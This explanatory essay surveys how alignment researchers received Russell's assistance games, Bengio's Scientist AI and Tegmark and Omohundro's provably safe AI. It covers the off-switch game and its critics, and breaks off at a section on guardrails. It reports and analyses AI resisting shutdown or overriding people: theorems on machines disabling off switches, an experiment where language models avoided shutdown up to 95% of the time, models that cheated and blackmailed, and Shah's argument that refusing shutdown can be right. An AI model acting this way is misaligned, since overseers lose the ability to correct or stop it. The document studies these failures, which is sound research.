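# How AI alignment researchers received the research agendas of eminent late-career scientists

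## The scientists, their proposals and the field they entered

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The alignment community is made up of researchers who work on this problem in company laboratories, nonprofits and universities, and on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Most of them study AI models that already exist. In the past decade or so, a few scientists already well known for other work joined them, bringing their own research programmes. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed machines that stay uncertain about what people want. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed an AI that predicts and explains but pursues no goals. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed running powerful AI only with a mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements.

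All of these ideas found an audience, but it is less clear whether other researchers adopted them, and that depends a lot on what counts as adoption.

### How they came to AI safety

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had worried about the subject for longer than most. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interview in Quanta Magazine, he recalled that the 1994 edition of his textbook had a section called "What if we do succeed?", because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about it much. His research programme came twenty years later. According to the magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*, he was on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014, on his way to a choir rehearsal, when he concluded that a machine should never treat its objective as perfectly known. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research on "robust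 and beneficial" AI, and thousands of people signed it. The following year Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), with Russell as the last of the four authors, formalised the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. That August he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, still introduced him as the textbook's co-author. Russell's book *Human Compatible* presented the argument to the general public in 2019.

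Bengio turned to AI risk later and more abruptly. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and when the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2026, the host introduced him as the most cited living scientist in any field. His research career began in 1986, and he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that for most of it he did not think about the harm others might do with the results. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its competence than reassured by its failures. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but by mid-2023 he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

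According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Bengio decided that public warnings were not enough and in spring 2024 began the work that became LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation. The following February, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan for "Scientist AI". In March Bengio gave up the scientific directorship of Mila, the academic laboratory he had co-founded, and in June he announced LawZero (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*). He has since become blunter. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies, some of whom do alignment research, he described his own earlier attitude as motivated reasoning and asked them to consider quitting.

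Tegmark is a physicist. World Science Festival's *Max Tegmark* lists a Berkeley doctorate, a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 2004, more than 200 publications and two bestsellers, one on the mathematical nature of reality and the other, *Life 3.0*, on AI. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, so his interest in AI safety is about as old as Russell's programme. His technical proposal is newer. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set it out in *Provably safe systems*, which they call a manifesto. Much of his public work is political. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that he was in Washington that September, arguing after a bipartisan Senate briefing for an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American drug regulator. The 2023 manifesto had already made that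 comparison, but it proposed that computer chips enforce the safety standards automatically, by refusing to run any program that lacked a proof of compliance.

Omohundro is a poor example of a famous scientist who came to the field late. He took a doctorate in physics and then worked on programming languages, machine vision and machine learning, but he made his name in this field with a paper on AI safety, "The Basic AI Drives". He published it in 2008, when most of the field did not yet exist and eight years before Russell's centre opened. He argued that a capable enough system would tend to protect itself and gather resources whatever its final goal, since both help with nearly any goal. The argument is now widely used, and Bengio and colleagues cite Omohundro for it when they explain why an innocuous instruction might lead an AI to resist shutdown. Tegmark and Omohundro trace their joint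 proposal for provably safe AI partly to a paper Omohundro wrote in 2013. Tegmark's fame outside the field and Omohundro's reputation within it could each have contributed to any attention the proposal got. The other three were late only in the sense that they had made their reputations before they entered the field, and Russell was 53 when Quanta interviewed him.

### What they proposed

Designers of AI usually choose an objective for the machine to pursue, so the result can be no better than the objective they chose. Russell's alternative is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine both work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to find out by watching, asking and accepting correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then Russell's doctoral student and the lead author of the 2016 paper, gave an example to AXRP, a podcast about research on AI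 risk. A robot that watches someone's morning routine and copies it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A robot that solves the assistance game will have the coffee ready while the person is washing. Russell hopes that a machine in this position also has a reason to let people correct it or switch it off, because it might be wrong about what they want. Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool, and said that designing a present-day system as the solution to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe.

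Today's chatbots learn by imitating human writing and then by earning approval for their answers, and Bengio thinks both steps can give a system goals that nobody intended. The core of his proposal, Scientist AI, is a *Predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with 0.05 as the answer. Training would reward the Predictor for accuracy and never for the effects of its answers, and the training data would record a contested claim only as the fact that somebody made it. The most immediate use is as a *guardrail*. When another AI system proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the chance of harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the chance is too high. Bengio's team also hope to use it for scientific research and for designing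 more capable AI safely. They argued for all this in 2025 without equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then made a formal case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) limits that case to the danger of hidden goals in the Predictor itself, excluding deliberate misuse and any larger system that someone builds on top of it.

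Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy and mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using this difference to let people use an AI they do not trust. People, with AI assistance, write down precisely what a system must and must not do. An AI then writes the program together with a proof that it complies, and a simple checker, whose workings anyone can inspect, accepts or rejects the proof. They would extend the rule to physical equipment, so that a machine for synthesising DNA would not operate without a proof of safety. They thought neural networks, the technology behind all current leading models, were too messy inside to verify easily. Their most radical expectation was that AI would extract what the networks had learned and rewrite it as conventional code. People would use the networks to help with discovery but would mostly not deploy them.

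Although these proposals differ, in each the assurance of safety comes from how the system works, through an argument that people could in principle examine before switching it on. Russell was already talking in 2015 about AI "provably aligned" with human values, a phrase he admitted was deliberately provocative. Bengio's team call Scientist AI trustworthy and "safe by design", and Tegmark and Omohundro want literal proof.

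### The empirical agendas

Most alignment researchers instead get their assurance by experimenting on existing models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, sorts some 800 links to papers and posts into lines of research. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they concede that they mostly capture problems on which one can already write a paper, which probably overstates the share of empirical work somewhat. Even so, most of the research they list involves training, testing, monitoring or looking inside existing models.

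Preference training adjusts a language model so that it more often gives answers people approve of. In the usual method, as Booth describes it, the model produces thousands of responses, each response earns a reward or a penalty, and over millions of rounds the model shifts towards what gets rewarded. Teams at most large AI companies do this. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to find out what produces its behaviour. Researchers in this area have built tools and later dropped some of them. Arb Research's list of Google DeepMind's 2025 outputs includes a report of negative results for one popular technique, which the company's team then made a lower priority.

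Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, including when tempted to misbehave. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise. Monitoring means checking a model's outputs, its actions or the reasoning it writes out before answering while it works, and stepping in when something looks wrong. Researchers in a branch called control assume that the model is actively trying to subvert its overseers, and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway.

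Large language models made this kind of research dominant, mainly by giving researchers something to study. When Russell set out his programme in 2015, the impressive new system he discussed had taught itself to play Atari games. Researchers could learn little from it about whether a machine understands human wishes. Theorising about idealised rational agents was a sensible way to study machines that nobody had built. Bengio similarly remembers that he and his colleagues imagined human-level AI as quite different from existing methods, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. Language models are general enough to be plausible precursors of dangerous systems, and researchers can question them in plain English, retrain them and examine their internal workings. The models also began to do things that theorists had warned about. By mid-2025 Booth could point to systems that misled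 people, cheated, tried to avoid shutdown and resorted to blackmail, though almost always in experiments that strongly encouraged such behaviour.

Most AI companies pay for preference training, whatever they think about the risk of catastrophe, because a model that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests is also a better product.

According to Arb Research, the case for preference training rests on several assumptions, including that language models might scale all the way to general intelligence, that progress will be fairly smooth, and that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Tegmark and Omohundro called the fine-tuning of neural networks valuable but inadequate, especially when malicious people can obtain open-source models. Bengio's objection is more fundamental, because he suspects that the training itself produces unwanted goals. Yet his proposal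 may be easier to adopt than provably safe AI, which would require companies to replace their models. A Scientist AI guardrail would serve the same role as the classifiers and monitors that companies already put around models they do not fully trust.

### Four meanings of influence

Calling one of these scientists influential could mean that people discussed his proposal, cited it, worked on it, or built AI differently because of it.

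Famous people attract a lot of discussion in interviews, forum threads, book reviews and opinion surveys, but some of it concerns the person more than the idea. For example, the "FDA for AI" that Tegmark promotes in Washington would not require a theorem about any program, and Bengio's briefing to the United Nations Security Council in the autumn of 2026 was about a run of recent AI incidents. Careful readers also don't always adopt the ideas they read about. Bengio read a preprint of *Human Compatible* in 2019. By his account, he understood Russell's argument intellectually and became more aware of the risk, but carried on with the research he was already doing. He changed direction later, because of a chatbot.

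Citation counts, though they look more objective, combine citations made for very different reasons. Bengio and colleagues cite *Human Compatible*, alongside books by Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the comparison between building superhuman AI and creating a new, cleverer species. A tally would include this citation even though it supports a point about the danger and has nothing to do with assistance games. The proposers also cite one another, which raises the counts but shows little about how other researchers received their work.

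Work by others is harder to fake, and the evidence for it is who writes the follow-up papers, how many people spend their time on the idea, and who pays them. *Uptake* is a useful word for this if it covers only people outside the proposer's own group. Bengio's 2025 paper had 13 authors and the 2026 paper had 16, but he led both teams, so the increase is not uptake. Grants can also mislead, because a funder can hire people to work on a proposal that few researchers would have chosen unprompted. Counting papers can also miss influence. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 assistance-games paper, now appears in Arb Research's list of safety researchers at Google DeepMind, and a count of papers on assistance games would not capture any habits of thought she took with her.

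The strictest test is whether a proposal changed how companies build AI. Outsiders can observe this only in part, through published training methods, technical documentation and engineers' testimony about where an idea came from. A resemblance does not by itself show influence. Preference training, for instance, infers what people want from their judgements, much like Russell's proposal, but engineers could have arrived at it without him. The test also suits some proposals better than others. If assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis, as Hadfield-Menell said, they could serve their purpose without any company building one. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a global industry standard for hardware, so analysis alone would not be success for them.

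A proposal can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. A much-cited paper may not affect any product, and engineers may adopt a technique without anyone outside their company noticing. Older proposals have also had more time to gain followers, which distorts the comparison. At the end of 2026, the assistance-games paper was ten years old, the provable-safety manifesto three, and Scientist AI less than two.

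## Arguments for and against assistance games

Because Russell and his colleagues stated their proposal mathematically, other researchers have been able to identify several exact conditions under which it fails. Most of the argument is about the claim that a machine unsure of what people want will let them switch it off.

### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game by a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions for the person and another for the machine, and the probability of each next state after both have acted. A reward function R(s, a, b; θ) assigns a number to each combination of state s, human action a and machine action b, where θ represents what the person cares about. Only the person observes θ, but both players start with the same probabilities for its possible values. At each step, both players observe the state, act, observe each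 other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that Russell helped to develop, also infers people's goals from their behaviour, but it assumes that they behave as they would if they were alone. In an assistance game, they have a reason to teach the machine. In the 2016 paper's example, a person makes two office supplies, and the machine can then make either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Someone with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips, so if she were alone she would make two of them, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a machine that started with every value of θ equally likely, and assumed she was choosing as she would alone, would estimate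 θ at about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. Nobody has to program this teaching in, because both players benefit from it.

Games in which each player has private information are usually far too hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier, because the machine needs to keep track only of its current belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) then reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the person be perfectly rational.

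### Why the machine leaves its switch alone

Russell sums up Omohundro's argument about self-protection as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a positive reason for a machine to leave its off switch working. Their machine is considering an action worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or defer by announcing its plan and waiting. If it defers, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so deferring yields the larger of U and 0.

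If the machine defers, its expected payoff is E[max(U, 0)], the average of the better outcome in each case. If it decides alone, its expected payoff is at most max(E[U], 0), the better of two averages. This is never higher, and it is strictly lower whenever the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. So the machine defers, even if it is already fairly confident that the action is good. If the person presses the switch, the action must have been bad, so a machine whose only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences loses nothing by being switched off.

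This works only because the person's choice carries information about U. If the machine expected the choice to have nothing to do with the merits of the plan, waiting would never be better than both acting and switching itself off.

To see what happens when people make mistakes, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person gives the wrong answer with probability e.

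- Acting yields 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1).
- Deferring yields 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, or 10(p − e), because good actions go ahead unless the person wrongly stops them and bad ones go ahead only if the person wrongly approves them.
- Switching off yields 0.

With a person who errs one time in ten (e = 0.1), the machine's choice depends on its confidence as follows.

| Confidence that the action is good (p) | Act | Defer | Switch off | Best choice |
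|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | −0.5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 0 | Act or defer |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0 | Act |

Deferring is better than acting when p is less than 1 − e, that is, when the machine is more likely to be wrong than the person. If the person never errs, the machine defers unless it is certain, as the theorem requires.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also derived the machine's incentive to defer, assuming that the person errs mostly when little is at stake and that the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². This incentive equals σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C), where E[π′] measures how closely the person's choices follow U and Pr(C) is the probability that the person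 overrules the machine's best guess. The incentive therefore grows with the machine's uncertainty and the person's competence, and shrinks as μ moves further from zero. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, relaxed the assumption about the form of human errors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to test an obvious remedy, making the machine less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. They found that this made the machine less useful, and that the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. This is discouraging because capable systems have a great many.

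### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection starts from the bottom row of the table. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and is usually cited to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. A machine that starts at p = 0.6 will defer, but as it learns from watching people, p moves towards 0 or 1. Once p passes 0.9 in the example, the machine stops deferring. It is "fully updated" when it has learned everything it expects to learn, and from then on it treats its best guess about human goals as a fixed goal.

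A machine that can plan ahead may not wait until then. Suppose it could disable its switch, study people until it knew for certain whether the action was good, and only then decide. Its expected payoff would be 10p, which is 6 at p = 0.6, compared with 5 for deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded the point in their paper's conclusion. Their proof assumes that the machine's only source of information is the person's decision whether to use the switch, and they noted that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then choose.

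Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), about the dispute between MIRI and Russell's centre, brought the argument to a wider audience. Alexander imagines a machine with three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. The machine can now rule out blue paperclips, but if it picks one of the other two, it has an even chance of being wrong. Russell's side would expect it to let itself be switched off, because people left to themselves will pursue what they really want, and that probably overlaps with the machine's target better than a guess would. With millions of theories, even a slight overlap would be enough. MIRI answers that the machine would do better to refuse, find out people's favourite colour,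 and then fill the universe with paperclips in that colour.

In Alexander's deliberately absurd paperclip example, all three of the machine's theories about human goals are wrong, so no amount of evidence can lead it to the truth. Russell objected to this when Alexander showed him the post. He wrote that a machine could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. In his view, a sensible designer would start with a broad range of possible goals, and the machine would converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. If its final idea of human goals were off by 0.1%, he argued, people would still get 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would manage alone.

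Yudkowsky replied that a machine would stop listening, even without being certain, once it expected the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefits, and that it could predict this and protect itself in advance. He also thought that any learning rule people currently know how to write would settle on an average far from real human values, and that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. Alexander declined to take a side, but said the disagreement depended on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody could correct.

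Rohin Shah, who co-wrote a 2020 paper with Russell on the advantages of assistance games, has a different reply. He accepts that an assistant may refuse to be switched off and thinks refusing can be right. He points out that if a toddler in a tantrum wishes its parents were dead, parents devoted to the toddler's interests will not act on the wish. In the example, a machine at p = 0.95 is right more often than the person it overrules. Shah also expects a well-designed assistant to be very patient before it settles on anything. A superintelligent system with billions of years ahead of it could take a thousand of them to study a single question about what people want, if the answer had even a small chance of greatly improving the outcome.

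Shah's reply depends on the machine having the right range of possible human goals and the right account of how people's behaviour reveals them, and he says nobody knows how to write down either one. He also concedes that a machine that will not let people switch it off leaves less room for mistakes, though he doubts that a slight error would produce a machine willing to murder people, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered. In one online exchange he put the chance that this objection would eventually defeat the approach at about 50%. He thought the case for pursuing assistance games would be obvious at those odds if there were no other objections.

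Uncertainty about human goals will not by itself keep a machine permanently correctable, so the strongest form of the promise about the off switch fails. People most need the switch when the machine has learned the wrong thing about what they want. The objection is much weaker against the broader idea that a machine should work out what people want and help them get it, because losing the switch matters little if the machine's model of people is good enough.

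### When the machine misjudges people

Both p and e in the example are the machine's own estimates, and either can be wrong. Suppose the machine is 95% confident that an action is good, but actions of that kind are good only 30% of the time. It acts, and the person loses 4 on average, when deferring would have gained them 2. Or suppose it estimates that people err 30% of the time when they really err 10%. It will then stop asking at 70% confidence instead of 90%, and overrule people who are more likely to be right than it is.

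Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, tested how easily deference breaks down by relaxing three assumptions one at a time. One was that the game lasts a single round. In a game of 100 rounds, a machine that proposes an action and is told "switch off" learns that the action was bad, but some other action might still be good in the remaining 99 rounds. Its best move is to ignore the instruction, do nothing for a turn and then propose something else. They repaired this by letting the person say "wait" as well as "switch off". If the person still says "switch off", the machine can infer that it has nothing better to offer.

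Freedman and Gleave next let the person make mistakes. People find long, complicated plans hard to judge, so a machine that accounts for this has more reason to overrule them on the plans where oversight matters most. The machine could ask about one small step at a time, but that relies on the third assumption, that asking carries no penalty. They imagine a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. In the numerical example, the advantage of asking over acting is 10(1 − p − e), which is only 0.5 when p = 0.85 and e = 0.1. If the penalty for interrupting the person is larger than that, the machine will not ask.

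These failures are milder than the ones MIRI described. In most of them the machine pauses, looks for more information or acts on something it has good reason to think harmless, and Freedman and Gleave suggest that deference might degrade gracefully. A commenter on their post was less reassured, arguing that the danger is a mistaken model of human irrationality rather than the irrationality itself, since a machine that knew exactly how people go wrong could correct for it. One of the two researchers agreed that this problem was severe and thought it impossible to eliminate without fully simulating human minds, but preferred to look for methods that would work tolerably well with a flawed model.

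I think the difficulty lies here, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) suggests the same.

In that version, the machine estimates the person's preferences with a machine-learning model. If the person is not fully rational, the machine can have a reason to keep its off switch only if the model leaves room for uncertainty about those preferences. Even then, a machine that is appropriately uncertain can still disable the switch.

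### Later theorems about deference

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, which is hard to defend when the machine has more sensors and thinks faster than its owner. Russell co-wrote the paper, which appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2025.

The main example is about deleting files. The person's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The machine has code that suits only one of the two versions, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1.0 is worth +3 on that version and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Code for version 2.0 is worth +5 on that version and −5 on version 1.0, which it crashes.

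If the machine always asks, the best the person can do is approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She is therefore better off when the machine sometimes acts without asking, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goals.

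Garber and colleagues proved that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can safely make all the decisions. When each player knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the machine ask less often. In a variant with three system versions, the machine always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Asking works partly as a signal, because the person can infer from the question which code the machine has, and better information can change which signal is most useful to her. Letting the machine send messages does not reliably make it ask more either. In some games, one extra possible message takes it from always asking to almost never asking.

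These theorems identify limits to the proposal but do not show that it would do harm, because the machine is defined to bypass the person only when that raises their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues worry that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, in which case a machine that maximises it could avoid shutdown for bad reasons. They also leave open whether games like theirs are common in real life. Their proofs still assume a single round, no penalty for asking questions and a rational person, so the problems they found are in addition to those Freedman and Gleave raised.

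Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, disputes the claim that an AI assistant will always defer to a human. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob misheard her or because she is fooling herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob stops asking once ε passes about 1.2%.

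The threshold is so low because Alice loses only 5 on average from a bad booking, but 45 when a good one is wrongly cancelled. Higher stakes can raise it. If the bad outcome in the earlier example were −1,000 instead of −10, a machine facing a person who errs one time in ten would keep asking until it was about 99.9% confident. This is reassuring only if the machine recognises the danger. In Neth's own high-stakes case, Rob is confident that people will approve of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, so it carries out the plan without asking.

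Neth also separates learning from deferring, which the original paper had treated as nearly the same thing. A machine that maximises expected value will always accept free information, but it may listen to Alice's objection and book the hotel anyway. Other machines can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead them, either because they give extra weight to worst cases or because they are not certain they will update their beliefs correctly. A realistic machine should have some of this uncertainty, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

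Assistance games were supposed to spare designers from specifying human goals correctly. Neth concludes that designers still face a similar problem, because whether Rob defers depends on its starting beliefs about those goals, which are presumably just as hard to specify. Strong results require strong assumptions about the machine, and those may not hold for any real system. This defeats the claim that such machines would be provably safe to switch off. Neth accepts that they might defer most of the time, and does not object to the broad idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along.

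Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, responded in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) by rewarding deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The machine's objective has five parts, in order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Waiting for approval scores +1 on the first part, and acting alone or switching itself off scores −1. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. In a single round, the best policy is therefore always to ask, whatever the person and the machine each know, and even if the person makes mistakes. This removes the odd reversals in Garber and colleagues' games.

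A second theorem covers many rounds and machines that create copies of themselves, and it allows for some error in learning the five parts. Its conditions are much stricter than they look. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi requires each of three safety margins to exceed a quantity that grows with γ, the value the machine gives to a reward one step away relative to the same reward now. The smallest margin is always less than α₄, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while the quantity is always more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), so the requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/9. A machine that discounts future rewards this heavily would be little use for long projects, which are where people would most want the guarantee.

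Nayebi also proves that a machine can be perfectly correctable and still do harm. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that a person presses the off switch whenever the expected result is worse than shutdown. He describes the main remaining challenge as training a system to measure honesty, impact and the rest accurately. His construction answers MIRI's objection in theory, since a machine rewarded for deferring has no reason to stop deferring once it is confident, but it does so by abandoning Russell's explanation of why a machine would defer.

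Deference on these terms can reduce the payoff. At p = 0.95 in the worked example, Nayebi's machine would ask and get 8.5 when it could have had 9. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem generally impose a high "safety tax" of this kind, and that the case for accepting it is weaker than its supporters think. A machine might have one goal that favours resisting shutdown and others, such as respect for human preferences, that outweigh it. Thorstad also examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen language models, partway through a set of maths problems, that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to accept shutdown cut that to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third,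 Grok 4. Those models date from 2025 and nothing important was at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence in either direction about more powerful systems.

Russell has had modest success in getting other researchers to take up his ideas. Researchers outside his group have adopted the off-switch game as a shared test case, though many of them use it to show where his solution stops working. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the whole shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game.

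### The missing instructions for building one

Shah also thinks assistance games describe well what people should want from AI but don't explain how to get it from a neural network. To solve an assistance game directly, a machine needs an explicit list of possible human goals with a probability for each, and nobody has good techniques for doing this with anything as complicated as real human preferences. Shah expected human-level AI to arrive before anyone developed such techniques.

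Deep learning makes assistance games harder to apply. Training searches a vast space of possible programs for one that scores well. For assistance games to make the result safe, that program itself would have to track its uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by observing them. But training constrains only what the program does on the training examples. Many programs would behave identically on those examples, and only some of them would reason like an assistant. Shah says that anyone who tries to find those programs ends up rediscovering the problems that the rest of the alignment community already works on.

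Alexander made a similar point in his post, and Russell answered that it applied only to systems built entirely from deep learning. He argued that future AI might combine neural networks with more programmable parts, just as DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero combines a neural network with an old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky granted that such systems can pursue simple goals in a fully specified environment like a board game, but he denied that anyone knew how to give one a goal about things in the outside world, even something as simple as a paperclip. AssistanceZero, a later system that plays an assistance game in Minecraft, roughly follows the approach Russell described.

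Developers may also be able to train AI systems to defer directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI will tend to treat human override as a cost whatever its goal, and describes uncertainty about goals as the best available reply to this argument. It conjectures that real systems will mostly behave as if their goals were settled. But it acknowledges the possibility, which it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that training a model to defer and penalising it for avoiding shutdown could produce a stable habit of accepting correction. If so, developers could get the behaviour Russell wanted without building a machine that reasons about θ, though they would have no proof that the habit would hold in unfamiliar situations.

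This objection best explains why an alignment researcher might admire assistance games but work on something else. Its force depends on how people build AI, so it is not a refutation. Shah said that if he shared Russell's expectations about how AI would be built, and had to choose an existing agenda, he would choose assistance games. But the leading systems have come from scaled-up deep learning, as Shah expected, and for those systems the theory describes a goal but not how to achieve it.

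## Arguments for and against Scientist AI

Unlike Russell's proposal, Bengio's starts with how to train a neural network. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded on 16 April 2026, Bengio said that Scientist AI could keep the network designs, optimisation methods and raw text behind today's language models. It would change how engineers present the text to the network and what they reward the network for. Some critics accept that these changes would make hidden goals less likely, but doubt that much of the safety would remain once people used the predictions.

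### How the Predictor would learn

Before training, software would rewrite every piece of text as a statement that is certainly true. It would state measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and record nearly everything else as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. A record that the society said this is true whether or not the claim itself is. Engineers would choose between the two forms for a whole database at a time, so nobody would have to check individual sentences. The 2026 paper lists what this step must achieve but does not include an algorithm for it.

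A small calculation shows why the tag matters. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true before anyone mentions it, and that a given person would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Once someone asserts it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is true as

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.009 / 0.207 ≈ 0.04.

A system that recorded the sentence as a fact would have assigned it a probability of 1. Repetition is stronger evidence if the speakers reached their views independently. Two independent assertions raise the probability to 17%, and four raise it to 81%. But if the other three speakers only copied the first, they add no information and the probability should stay at about 4%. The system therefore also needs to model why people say what they say.

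In training, that account would come from hidden statements, whose truth the system has to estimate because the data do not record it. A component called the Explainer proposes a few hidden statements that might explain a record, and the Predictor gives each a probability. For the Flat Earth record, one might be that the society's members share a false belief for social reasons. When a record has the form "someone said X", the Explainer must also include "X is true". This gives the Predictor practice at judging claims about psychology or politics, where verified facts are scarce. The verified facts from mathematics and programming serve mainly to teach the Predictor what the factual form means, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could not do without them.

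Training penalises any departure from the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that each statement should have given the data and some neutral starting assumptions, such as a preference for shorter explanations. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it estimates this probability without adjusting it for the effect the answer will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong because of poor data or too little computing power.

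Users would then ask their questions in the factual form. A language model tends to answer as some person might, but the Predictor would have to estimate whether the statement itself is true, having learned from the beginning to distinguish "X" from "someone said X".

This works only if the factual form keeps its ordinary meaning in subjects where training could never check it. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because one fact about a drug can explain thousands of articles, remarks and measurements, and a hidden statement with some private meaning would explain them less well. They have not proved this and treat it as an assumption to test. Bengio (2025) named the same step in a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, when an audience member asked which part of the plan might turn out to be hard.

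### How the guardrail decides

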